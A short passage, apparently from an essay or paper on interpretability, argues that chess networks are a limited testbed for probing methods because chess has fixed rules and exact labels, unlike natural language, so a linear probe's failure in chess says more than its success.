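The features that make chess convenient also limit what it can show about other networks. All chess networks play by the same rules for the same goal, and the board contains all the information they need. Language models may be trained on different texts, and researchers may not agree on which sentences are sarcastic, let alone have a function that computes sarcasm. If a concept appears in every chess network tested, the reason may be that the rules of chess allow few alternatives, which is not true of natural language.

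A probing method's failure in chess is better evidence of how it will perform in other domains than its success is. If linear probes rank concepts poorly in chess, where the labels are exact and games provide an independent check, there is little reason to trust their rankings in domains that have neither. Probes that work well in chess could still fail in those harder domains.
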